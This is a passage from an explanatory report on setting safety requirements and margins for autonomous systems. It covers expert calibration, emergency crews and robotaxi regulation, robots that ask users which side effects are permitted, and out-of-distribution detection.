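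People outside the engineering team can help quantify requirements as well as list them. Hawkins and colleagues name three sources for deciding how much risk is acceptable: an existing system, safety standards, and the views of stakeholders who know the setting well. They also point out that some errors are more dangerous than others, as when a car misreads a 40 mph sign as 70 mph rather than 30 mph. A firefighter could similarly explain that a vehicle stopping 20 metres too early is a nuisance, while one that stops on a hose may cut off the water.

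Interpreting vague thresholds in advance is new to some of the experts, because society has often let a qualified driver or doctor do it on the spot. When a learned component takes over the decision, someone has to interpret the threshold during design. AMLAS expects this to take repeated exchanges between domain experts and developers, so a single interview will rarely be enough.

### Structured expert judgement

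People who know a place well can still be too sure of their estimates. If someone gives many ranges and claims to be 90% certain of each, about one in ten should miss the true value, but people are commonly wrong much more often. Structured expert judgement measures this overconfidence before anyone relies on the estimates. Its best-known form is Roger Cooke's classical model.

Each person answers calibration questions, to which the analyst knows the answers but the person does not. For example, the delivery vehicle's designers might ask on how many days the council cleared leaves from a certain lane last November. For each question, the person gives a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the person is well calibrated, 5% of the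 true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

With N questions, the method compares the shares that actually fall in each part, sᵢ, with the expected shares, pᵢ:

calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

The sum is the same divergence that Stefani and colleagues used for their altitude data. The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated person would do at least this badly by luck. Here are three invented people who each answered ten questions:

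| Person | True answers below the range | In the lower part | In the upper part | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street-cleaning supervisor | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident contractor | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Manager who pads every range | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |

The classical model also gives each person an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and multiplies it by the calibration score to get a weight. Even if the contractor's information score were double the supervisor's, the supervisor would have more than 200 times the contractor's weight. Analysts can exclude anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. Scores based on only ten questions are rough, but the difference between these two people's scores is easily large enough to tell them apart.

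Suppose the contractor thinks the unsurveyed cobbled lanes add 1 to 2 metres to the vehicle's stopping distance, while the supervisor thinks they add 0.5 to 5. The weighted range will be close to the supervisor's. If the designers accept a 5% chance that the added distance will exceed their buffer, they can reduce the buffer from 6 metres to about 5. If they had believed the contractor, they would have reduced it to 2.

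The calibration score hardly penalises padded ranges, which is a weakness for designers trying to remove excess margin. None of the true answers fell outside the manager's ranges, and the manager gets less weight mainly because wide ranges have a low information score. Designers should check how often the true answers fall outside a person's ranges, since someone who is never wrong about a 90% range has probably made it too wide.

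In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 studies by holding back some of the calibration questions. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the studies, on a measure that combined accuracy with narrowness. The performance-weighted ranges were about twice as informative but somewhat less accurate statistically. Calibration can therefore narrow a group's range, but some of that narrowing may be unjustified.

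### Disagreements and checking

When people disagree about a fact, such as whether a lane floods, the designers can check records or visit after heavy rain. When the only evidence is expert judgement, discussion may work better than a vote. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled images for a machine-learning model. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote.

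Other disagreements are about how much risk is acceptable. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* warns that stakeholders may differ on what is sufficiently safe, so it recommends involving a range of them. Measurement will not settle whether a faster delivery is worth a slightly greater risk to someone crossing the street. A vote would be unfair if most voters receive parcels and few cross there. Someone accountable has to decide, and should record who objected and why.

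The designers should then take the resulting requirements back to the people they interviewed. AMLAS describes two common checks, expert review of the documents and simulation of a system that obeys the requirements. A firefighter may have more to say about a simulation of the vehicle at a fire than about a 5-pixel tolerance. For example, the simulated vehicle might stop well short of the hoses, as the firefighter asked, but park beside the hydrant. The designers would then need to add hydrants to the requirement, since nobody had mentioned them in the interview.

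### Emergency crews and robotaxis

In April 2024, researchers in Texas held a summit of first responders, regulators and developers of automated vehicles, at which Waymo and Cruise demonstrated their cars. *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025) describes issues that came up in several of the discussions. The state's standard hand signals might not work with automated vehicles. Responders had difficulty recognising the vehicles and finding a number to call, and could wait a long time for a remote operator. They also needed to know whether the automation was on and how to override it.

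The researchers used the summit and other input from first responders to describe 19 situations, including a crash, a battery fire and traffic control without a safety driver. They based their advice partly on established procedures for ordinary vehicles, and recommended testing the advice with responders and working automated vehicles under simulated conditions.

Two years later, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. NHTSA (2026) had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. In its letter of 8 July, the agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", called on developers to fix the problem, and announced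 meetings with them by the end of the month.

A fire crew could have supplied most of this requirement before any vehicle arrived. In the terms that Zave and Jackson use, it might look like this, with invented figures:

- R: the vehicle does not enter an emergency scene or delay a crew.
- S: the vehicle recognises cones, flares and hoses from 50 metres away, stops without blocking the road, and moves aside within 15 seconds of a crew member's signal.
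- D: crews use signals that the vehicle can recognise, and nobody at the scene is free to move it by hand.

The last part of D is easy to get wrong, because a designer might assume that someone at the scene can drive a stuck vehicle away. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, pointed out that crews do not bring extra people to do this. A crew member would know that from experience, but a road survey would not include it.

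Crash statistics would not reveal the problem either, because they leave out vehicles that block emergency responders or bike lanes, as Streetsblog USA's opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) notes. Nolte, Salem and colleagues explain in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) that many technical standards interpret risk in terms of physical harm, whereas broader definitions can include flawed interactions with emergency responders. Designers who adopt the narrower definition may never think to interview a fire crew.

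Texas now requires commercial operators to give the state a plan explaining how emergency crews should deal with their automated vehicles. Trefz and colleagues had recommended making such plans a condition of deployment. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) presents the rules as following cases in which robotaxis blocked responders, though the legislature had passed the law in 2025. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the state motor-vehicle department could enforce the authorisation rules from 28 May 2026. Operators certify that they have submitted a plan and acknowledge that their vehicles meet other conditions, such as the ability to obey traffic laws. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans, including those for Waymo and Tesla's robotaxi.

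This helps a crew that finds one of the vehicles at a crash, but the rule covers how crews should handle the vehicle and does not by itself give them a say in how it behaves. The department can act against an authorisation only when a vehicle's operation could result in serious bodily injury, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). A blocked ambulance could meet that standard if the patient is in danger, but a car that delays a police officer for two minutes at a minor crash probably would not.

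In *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA announces that it has started developing performance standards for automated vehicles. Stillman reports that the agency plans to ask the public and industry which "behavioral competencies" the standards should cover. A competency with a test would be much closer to an AMLAS requirement than a plan filed with a state, provided that emergency crews help to write the test.

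### Three uses in practice

The University of York's clinical guidance comes from a project on an autonomous infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients in intensive care. *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* suggests using interviews or simulations with stakeholders to find requirements, then asking for feedback on a prototype. Clinicians might ask for a manual override, training that maintains their own skills, and alerts that show them what the system is doing without overloading them. The guidance advises against relying on stakeholder input alone.

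These are sensible requirements, and engineers who had tested only the pump might have missed them. But they are examples of what stakeholders "might produce", with no count of participants or comparison with a pump designed without their help. Nearly all of them require developers to provide something extra. The main exception is the warning about too many alerts, which could stop a cautious designer from adding an alarm for every small change.

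Researchers have also derived requirements for vision systems by measuring what people can see. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2022) starts from the principle that a change to an image that does not affect a human's decision should not affect the machine's either. About 2,000 participants classified images altered in eight ways, such as by adding noise or blur. The results showed how much of each change people could tolerate. Within that range, one kind of requirement is that the machine's accuracy must not fall, and another is that its predictions must stay the same.

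The team then tested 13 existing image classifiers and found weaknesses that other methods had missed. Their approach uses measurements, rather than a guess, to set how much blur a system should withstand. Human vision is only a starting point for the delivery vehicle, because some people will be in the road when the fog is too thick for a driver to see them. The vehicle still has to avoid them, perhaps by driving more slowly or staying in the depot. In addition, the participants were classifying pictures, so the study does not show how much blur a braking system can tolerate on a wet street.

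*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of ordinary practice among developers, but the responses date from April to June 2019. Of the 129 respondents, 110 had used autonomous systems or model-based software engineering in their projects and continued past the first question. The survey asked how they had specified the requirements for each autonomous component and what difficulties they had met, and also covered standards, testing and bugs.

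The survey describes how developers worked in 2019, before several guidelines for autonomous systems existed, and the researchers are repeating it to see what has changed. But its respondents were developers and other technical experts, and none of its research questions was about whether consulting users changed a margin.

### Whether involvement narrows margins

A direct test would give two teams the same vehicle, the same streets and the same accepted level of risk, but only one team would interview local people. The researchers would compare the stopping allowances the teams chose, then measure on the streets how much the vehicle needed. A smaller allowance would count as an improvement only if it still covered the need as often as the accepted level of risk required. Otherwise, the interviews might just have made the team overconfident.

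None of the three works above made such a comparison. Colson and Cooke come closest, because they measured how much narrower the weighted ranges became and whether the truth still fell inside them. But they compared ways to combine experts' answers, so their result does not show what a team would have done without experts.

There is much more research on whether involving users makes software projects succeed. Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi (2015), in *A systematic review on the relationship between user involvement and system success*, examined 87 empirical studies and found a positive relationship in 52, a negative one in 12 and an unclear one in 23. An earlier meta-analysis by Jun He and William King (2008), *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, found that user participation had stronger effects on people's attitudes and behaviour than on productivity.

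This is a reason to involve users, but it is weak evidence about margins. A hospital's staff may be satisfied with a system because they helped design it, even if its margins are far too large. Successful projects may also be the ones with enough time and money to consult people, in which case the consultation may not have caused the success.

The boiler study is some evidence against the claim, because the clinical requirements contained margins before the engineers added their own. People who would have to live with a failure have good reason to ask for more than they need. The emergency-crew case also adds to what a vehicle must handle, since a developer who had planned only for ordinary traffic would now have to account for smoke, flares and hand signals.

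Defenders of elicitation can rightly reply that those margins were too small, so increasing them was an improvement. But the claim then becomes that involving people moves a margin towards the correct size, which may be larger or smaller. On the icy service road, the manager's records could justify a higher speed. At the fire station, the crew might ask for a wider clear space at the exit and less hesitation everywhere else.

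The designers can reduce padding by keeping their own allowance as a separate figure that everyone can see. The cleaner who asked for 4 metres may then give her true figure of 2, unless, like Volvo's designers, she fears that someone will take the spare space.

People can also lack the knowledge that the designers want. A firefighter knows what happens at a fire but not how smoke affects a particular camera. Knowledge of one site may also not apply to another. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. These models are highly sensitive to admission criteria, which vary between hospitals and with demand for beds. A doctor could describe one hospital's practice accurately and still mislead a developer who plans to sell the model to another hospital. The designers can reduce this problem by asking people only about what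 they have seen and using tests to find out the rest.

People who have knowledge but no influence are harder to help. When Waymo launched in San Diego in September 2026, a council member complained that local elected officials had not had a chance to design policies for it, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). A state commission had approved the service despite a formal protest from the local transit agency. Waymo replied that it was deeply invested in local collaboration and had already trained nearly 300 first responders in the city. In Austin, first responders trained to handle Tesla's Cybercabs before severe weather (Leh, 2026, *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*). Training helps crews cope with the vehicles, but they can change the vehicles only if the company acts on what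 they say.

The Texas summit had a similar limit. Developers heard responders describe the problems with hand signals and remote operators, yet NHTSA was still documenting interference two years later. The companies may not have given the problems enough priority, or they may have tried to solve them and found it difficult. When Trefz and colleagues later asked operators in Texas for contact details for emergency crews, several did not respond.

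A Berkeley researcher is surveying first responders across the United States about their encounters with automated vehicles. The survey is anonymous and takes less than ten minutes. Its results could help shape vehicle design, according to Police1's *Survey asks police, fire and EMS*. But companies are not obliged to act on them. On 6 November, a driverless Waymo tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a California freeway so that officers could clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the officers blocked it with their cars, and that the highway patrol had not communicated with Waymo about the incident.

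A developer could give such people more influence by recording each concern, its decision and its reasons, and showing the record to whoever raised the concern. A regulator could require that record before deployment and ask the fire service whether it is accurate. The crew might still not get what it asked for, but a developer who refused a request would at least have to explain why.

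## Agents that ask users which constraints matter

Even a developer who consults widely before launch cannot ask about every job that users will give the system. An agent, which is a system that chooses its own actions towards a goal, can ask its user some of the remaining questions as they arise. Suppose the delivery vehicle's makers also build a small robot that carries parcels from the kerb to a desk in an office building. The shortest way to the desk crosses a pale carpet, the robot's wheels are wet, and nobody has mentioned the carpet. The robot could cross it anyway, go the long way round whenever it rains, or ask the user what to do.

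Asking about everything would burden the people in the office too much, so the robot needs a way to decide which questions are worth their time.

### Acting only with permission

Researchers often model such a job as a Markov decision process. At each step the robot is in some state, such as "at the front door, carpet clean". It takes an action, which leads to a new state with a known probability and earns a reward or a penalty. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the model needs no record of how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and its value is the expected total reward,

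V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes each state by its features, such as whether the carpet is clean and where each box stands. The robot may change free features, such as its own position, but must never change locked ones. The remaining features are unknown because the user has not said whether they may change. The robot treats them as locked until the user explicitly permits a change.

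A linear program finds the best policy under this limit. Its variables x(s, a) give the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The program maximises the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a). One set of constraints makes the visits to each state match the arrivals there. Another sets x(s, a) to zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. Opening an unknown door violates this second set even if the robot closes the door again.

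Treating unknown features as locked works like a safety margin. If the people in the office don't mind a dirty carpet, the agent's detours around it are unnecessary, and one truthful answer from them would let it stop taking those detours without risking anything they care about.

### Choosing a question by minimax regret

Some unknown features can never affect a robot's choice, so it has no reason to ask about them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot must turn off a switch in a room. The quickest path crosses a carpet. On the other paths, the robot goes through a door and either moves one of two boxes or goes round them, and it always has to open a second door. A third box and a third door are out of the way.

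The algorithm first assumes that every unknown feature is free to change and finds the best policy, which crosses the carpet. It then locks the carpet and solves again, and the new policy affects a box and the second door. It keeps locking combinations of the features found so far until no new ones appear. If the best policy doesn't affect a feature, locking that feature as well cannot change the policy, so the algorithm can skip many combinations, 11 of 16 in this example. The carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant, and the robot never asks about the other features.

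The robot may still have time for only a few questions. Let Q be the set of features it asks about, C the set that the user would really permit it to change, and u(Q, C) the value of the best policy once it has the answers. That policy may change only unknown features that are in both Q and C. The maximum regret of Q is

MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

where Q′ is any other set of questions of the same size. It is the most that the robot could lose by asking about Q when it could have asked about something else. The minimax-regret query is the Q for which this worst loss is smallest.

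Suppose the office robot's route with no side effects is worth 2. Moving a box would open a route worth 7, and crossing the carpet would open one worth 10. Neither of these two routes changes any other feature. The robot may ask one question.

| What the user would permit | Value after asking about the carpet | Value after asking about the box | Regret of asking about the carpet | Regret of asking about the box |
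|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the box | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the carpet | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The worst regret is 5 for the carpet question and 8 for the box question, so the robot asks about the carpet. Adding a route worth 12 that needed permission for both a door and a second box would not affect this choice, because no single question could open that route and the definition compares a question only with others of the same size.

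The minimax regret rule ignores how likely each answer is. Suppose people let robots move boxes 90% of the time but let them dirty carpets only 20%. Asking about the box then has an expected value of 6.5, and asking about the carpet has an expected value of 3.6. A robot with good records of past answers should use them, and minimax regret makes more sense in a new building where the robot has none.

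When a robot can ask more than one question, asking only about the best route can be a mistake. Suppose it has to pass through two rooms and may ask about two carpets. In the first room it can cross carpet A with no penalty, cross carpet B with a penalty of 10, or go round both with a penalty of 20. In the second it can cross carpet C with no penalty or go round it with a penalty of 1. The best route crosses A and C. But if the robot asks about those two and the user refuses A, it has to take the penalty of 20 in the first room, when asking about B might have reduced that to 10. Its worst regret is 10. If it asks about A and B instead, its worst regret is 1, the penalty for going round C. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues show a case with the same two regrets.

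Their algorithm finds the best query without evaluating every one. It starts with any query, works out the worst case for it, and adds the features involved in that worst case to a pool. It then tries other queries from the pool, and stops when no worst case adds a new feature. They tested it on a simulated 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, in 1,500 trials. It always found a minimax-regret query, and took much less time than an exhaustive search. A greedy method that builds up the query from the most valuable routes did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only one or two carpets. When the robot could ask about most of them, almost any query was good. The algorithm's advantage over other methods was largest with four questions and ten relevant carpets, which allow 210 different queries.

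If the robot chooses a poor question, it loses time but is no less safe, because it still changes only what the user has permitted. In a large building, designers can therefore use rough approximations to choose questions, as long as they keep the permissions exact.

### Finding a safe plan, or showing that there isn't one

The 2018 method improves on a safe route the robot already has. Sometimes the robot has none, for example when every route to the desk would dirty, move or open something nobody has mentioned. For this case, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) propose a method in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. It uses an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change, and tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

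Suppose both routes to the desk go through the same closed door, after which one crosses a rug and the other requires moving a box. The chance of permission is 50% for the door and 60% each for the rug and the box. A robot that concentrates on the route most likely to be allowed asks about the rug first, because permission is more likely for the rug than for the door. If the answer is yes, it still has to ask about the door. This robot asks 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first lowers the average to 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes at once.

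The method finds such questions by keeping two lists. The first contains the routes, each with the features it would change. Once the user has refused at least one feature on every route, the robot has proved that no safe route exists. The second contains each minimal set of features that would block every route if the user refused the whole set. In the example, one set is the door alone and the other is the rug and the box. Once the user has permitted at least one feature in each set, the robot has found a safe route.

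A good question is likely to make progress on one list or the other. The simpler of two scoring rules is

score = P(yes) × share of blocking sets dealt with + P(no) × share of routes ruled out

For the door this gives 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. For the rug or the box it gives 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door. The rule can go wrong when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the chance of permission is 90% for the door but 10% for the rug and the box, there is probably no safe route, and the quickest way to prove it is to ask about the rug and then the box. Under the simple rule, the robot starts with the door and needs 2.71 questions on average. It needs 2.09 under a second rule that also estimates how many questions will remain after each answer.

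In simulations with up to 14 carpets, both rules needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. Computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, and both rules were far quicker. The second rule came closest to the ideal on a larger grid with 40 carpets.

A proof that no safe route exists is useful to the designers as well, because it shows that the job and the permissions conflict and that somebody has to relax one of them. Without such a proof, a robot might stand at the door, and the designers would not know whether it had met a real constraint or an over-specified one.

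### Worst-case planning and regret

Minimax regret can also choose the policy itself, and it often gives a less cautious one than planning for the worst case. Here are two plans for the delivery vehicle, both of which meet the safety requirement in either kind of weather:

| Plan | Deliveries on a dry day | Deliveries on an icy day |
|---|---|---|
| Winter route | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary route | 30 | 9 |

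Worst-case planning, or maximin, chooses the winter route because it makes 10 deliveries on its worst day, while the ordinary route makes 9. On a dry day, however, the winter route makes 20 fewer deliveries than the ordinary route. Minimax regret chooses the ordinary route because it never falls more than one delivery short of the better route for the day.

Both plans here are safe, which matters because regret only compares each plan with the best alternative in the same conditions. If every plan carried a high risk of hitting someone on ice, the least bad one would still have zero regret there. Designers should therefore apply the safety requirement first, then use regret to choose among the plans that meet it.

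Regret also depends, awkwardly, on which plans are available. Suppose the designers add a vehicle with studded tyres, which makes 30 deliveries on ice but only 4 on dry days, when most streets ban studs. The ordinary route's worst regret rises to 21, the winter route's stays at 20, and the studded vehicle's is 26. The winter route is now the best choice under minimax regret, although the first two plans have not changed and nobody will use the third. Leonard Savage, the statistician who suggested minimax regret, did not endorse it.

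The practical advantage of a regret-based approach is clearest when the system can ask questions. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, assume that each reward lies somewhere in a known range. The system asks whether a reward is at least the midpoint of its range, and the answer halves the range. Their best method asks about rewards that have a wide range and that the current policy, or the strongest alternative policy, would often collect.

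In tests on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. By the end, the ranges of possible reward values still had 67.8% of their original total width, so most of what the system didn't know made no difference to what it should do. A method that always halved the widest range reduced the total width to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly.

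In a second test, a system had to share computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Questions guided by regret covered about 12% of the combinations, compared with just over 68% for questions guided by worst-case value. Except early on, the regret-based policies also had better worst-case values than the policies designed to maximise worst-case value, because the regret-guided questions had been more useful. However, computing regret takes longer, and the exact method was practical only for small problems.

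Worst-case planning can also be too cautious because many methods let the imagined conditions change at every step, which allows impossible combinations such as ice with heavy rain. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) limits how often these conditions may change. Allowing changes only every few steps reduces the number of impossible combinations, but each plan takes longer to compute.

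Rigter and colleagues tested their method on medical treatment, disaster rescue and an underwater glider in uncertain currents. It generally had much lower worst-case regret than standard worst-case planning, partly because they scored every method by regret, which worst-case planning does not try to minimise. Regan and Boutilier's comparison is fairer in this respect because they measured both regret and worst-case performance.

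A system needn't rely on a single policy if somebody can identify the conditions just before it starts work. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, by Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), prepares a small number of policies in advance and uses whichever suits the conditions. Going from one policy to two removed all the regret on two of six benchmarks and reduced it substantially on the others. Adding more policies helped less. The paper's algorithm also found better single policies than earlier methods in some cases. On a taxi problem, for example, its worst regret was 12.5, compared with 21.3 for the best earlier method.

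For the delivery vehicle, this suggests preparing a dry-road policy and an icy-road policy. Two policies would be easier for a regulator to check than one for every micro-ODD. But the study assumes that the conditions are known correctly before work begins and do not change. If a burst pipe ices the road at noon, the vehicle will still be using its dry-road policy. The study also includes neither questions to users nor a worst-case planner for comparison, so it does not measure how much asking would add.

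### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Zhang and colleagues' robot learns nothing from what its designers left out, though an omission is sometimes informative. If the delivery vehicle's designers knew about gravel but set no penalty for driving on it, they probably don't mind the vehicle doing so. The lack of a penalty for driving over a fire hose isn't evidence of what they want if they never thought about fire hoses.

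Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this distinction precise in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treat the objective that the designers wrote down as evidence about what they want, and interpret it in the setting they had in mind when they wrote it. The model is

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V measures how good the resulting behaviour would be in the imagined setting, judged by the true objective, and β measures how reliably the designers choose well. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true objective, given the stated one.

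Suppose there is at first a 50% chance that gravel matters. The designers can include a penalty for gravel or leave it out, and the wrong choice would make the behaviour in their imagined town worse by 2.2 units. With β equal to 1, they make the right choice about 90% of the time. They leave the penalty out, so the chance that gravel matters falls from 50% to 10%. The imagined town has no hoses, so a penalty for hoses would not have changed the vehicle's behaviour there, and the chance that hoses matter stays at 50%.

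A cautious planner will then drive over gravel but keep off hoses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrated this kind of caution in a small simulated world where the designer had written an objective for terrain without lava. An agent that followed the objective literally might walk through lava, while one that allowed for what the designer had not considered tended to avoid it.

This caution can cause long delays in a new town, where the vehicle may meet many things its designers never imagined. It would have to avoid all of them, harmless or not, and could end up like the freezing robot. Asking a question can reduce the delay. Suppose a detour round a hose takes 4 minutes and asking the remote operator takes 1. If there is a 50% chance that the operator will say "drive on", asking saves 2 minutes of detour on average, which is more than the minute it takes, so the vehicle should ask.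 If the chance is only 10%, asking saves 0.4 minutes on average, so the vehicle should take the detour.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Sören Mindermann and colleagues, describes a system that asks its designers to compare possible objectives, choosing the comparisons expected to reveal most about the true one. This generalised better to new test environments than relying on a single stated objective. But both approaches need an accurate account of what the designers imagined. If the model of the town they imagined wrongly includes hoses, the system will treat their silence about hoses as permission.

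### Tuning a safety filter by preference

People often find it hard to quantify how cautious a robot should be, but they can watch two runs and say which they prefer. Engineers can use these comparisons to tune a safety filter, software that checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes it only when necessary.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter requires

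dh/dt ≥ −αh

so h may fall quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is close to zero. If h is the office robot's distance from a line half a metre in front of a person, the robot may approach the line at no more than α × h. At 2 metres from the line, that allows 1 metre per second if α is 0.5 per second, and 4 metres per second if α is 2. In an ideal model the robot never crosses the line in either case. The choice of α changes how boldly it approaches, so people can adjust it for comfort and speed without moving the line.

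Ryan Cosner and colleagues combined control barrier functions with preference learning in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2022). They argued that filters with robust guarantees often make robots too conservative and take expertise to tune. Their method learned from people's preferences and considered safety when choosing which settings to try. They used it in simulation and on a real four-legged robot that relied on its own perception.

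This is one of the more direct demonstrations that human feedback can help make a physical machine less cautious. But a preference for one run over another doesn't measure risk. If the robot's sensor overestimates distances by 30 centimetres, the robot can end up 30 centimetres over the line, and the person watching may like the smooth approach anyway. The engineers still have to work out the sensor's error and move the line to allow for it.

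The operator may also want the robot to be bolder than the person it approaches would like. That person should have a say in how bold it can be, and the operator can then choose among settings within that limit.

### Unlisted features, wrong answers and old permissions

Zhang and colleagues assume in both papers that the robot has a full list of the relevant features, and the 2020 paper adds that the user understands them. The robot protects listed features whose status is unknown, but it can't protect a feature that is missing from the list. Zhang and colleagues mention a household where an open door lets the cat escape. If the list includes the door but not the cat, the robot may ask about the door and get permission from a user who assumes that any sensible helper would watch out for the cat. The cat would then escape even though the robot had followed its rule.

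A longer list would help but would also make more work. The designers could instead have the robot describe its plan, for example "I will leave this door open for ten minutes", so that the user can consider consequences that are not on the list. This would provide some of the benefit of an interview but make the question longer.

The methods also assume that users answer correctly. A mistaken "yes" is worse than a mistaken "no" because it can cause damage rather than just delay the robot. If users wrongly permit a change to a locked feature 5% of the time, and the robot asks about ten locked features, there is a 40% chance that it gets at least one false permission. Asking fewer questions reduces both this risk and the burden on the user. The robot could ask for confirmation before doing anything it can't undo, although someone who misunderstood the question the first time may well misunderstand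 it again.

With methods that narrow a range, one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true value. If a reward is really 3 on a scale from 0 to 8 and the user says it is at least 4, the system discards every value below 4. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work, but they suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the true value is close to the one in the question. This is reasonable if the user has weighed the matter and is indifferent, but a mistake if the user has never thought about it. Comparisons have the same weakness. Six comparisons are enough to find the best of 64 filter settings if the person always answers consistently and likes settings less the further they are from the best one. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all six will be right only 53% of the time.

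The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Regan and Boutilier used simulations that supplied correct answers, not real users. They therefore show how much correct answers help and how few are needed, but not how often people would give them. A trial in a real office could record how often people change their minds, how often they permit something they later regret, and how soon they start saying yes just to end the robot's questions.

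Permission may also depend on circumstances. Zhang and colleagues give the example of interior doors that may stay open as long as the exterior doors are closed. They also tried adding doors that the robot may open if it closes them by the end of the job. When the robot could ask two questions and used the greedy method, it asked whether it could open one door and whether it had to close that door again. Under the minimax-regret method, it asked about the door and the carpet, since closing a door takes only one extra step.

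Their main methods treat each permission as independent of the others and assume that nothing changes unless the robot changes it. In an office, a box that was empty on Monday may hold glasses on Tuesday. Even if a permission has a 1% chance of lapsing each day, there is about a 26% chance that it will have lapsed after 30 days. Recording the reason with each permission would be better than asking again every morning, which would soon be as tiresome as asking about everything. If the receptionist lets the robot cross the carpet because workers are replacing it on Friday, the permission should end on Friday.

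## Revising the domain and the margin after deployment

The delivery vehicle's domain assumptions can stop being true after launch. For example, the arcade's manager may change the supervisor's hours, so that nobody has inspected the icy service road when the first delivery arrives. The designers therefore need a routine for monitoring the assumptions, detecting when conditions have left the domain, moving the vehicle to a safe fallback and recording the event. They then change the vehicle, the domain or the requirement.

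Some assumptions are easy to monitor. The vehicle can estimate the road's grip whenever it brakes hard and compare the result with the 5 m/s² that the designers assumed for wet roads. A stop at 4.2 m/s² may hurt nobody because the margin covered the difference, but the assumption was false on that street, and the designers should know. They can't design a check like this for an assumption that nobody wrote down, so the vehicle also needs a more general way to detect unusual conditions.

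### Detecting that conditions have left the domain

Researchers usually treat out-of-domain detection as part of out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike those a model learned from. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review its uses from design to operation. Like Ryan and McDermid, they distinguish the written operational design domain (ODD) from what the model has learned. For example, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the detector may not recognise it because few training images show it. The detector may also fail on a sign that is well represented in those images, because of how the developers trained it.

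The designers would repair each of these faults differently. They could keep the car out of China, collect more images of the rare sign, or retrain the detector with other settings if it never learned a sign in its training data. A common kind of alarm measures how far an input is from the training data. It should react to the Chinese sign and perhaps to the rare one, but it may well miss the sign the detector never learned, because the training data included that sign.

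The mix of inputs can change even when no single input is unusual. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which inputs become more or less common while the right answer for each stays the same. In November, for example, more of the delivery vehicle's stops are on wet leaves, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Because each image may look ordinary, the designers have to compare a whole month's log with the mix they planned for. Faulty hardware can cause a similar shift, as when a worn camera mounting starts to vibrate.

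### The alarm threshold as a margin

A detector of this kind typically gives each input a novelty score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can raise a false alarm, which interrupts the vehicle in conditions it could have handled, or miss a departure from the domain, which lets the vehicle continue in conditions it was not designed for.

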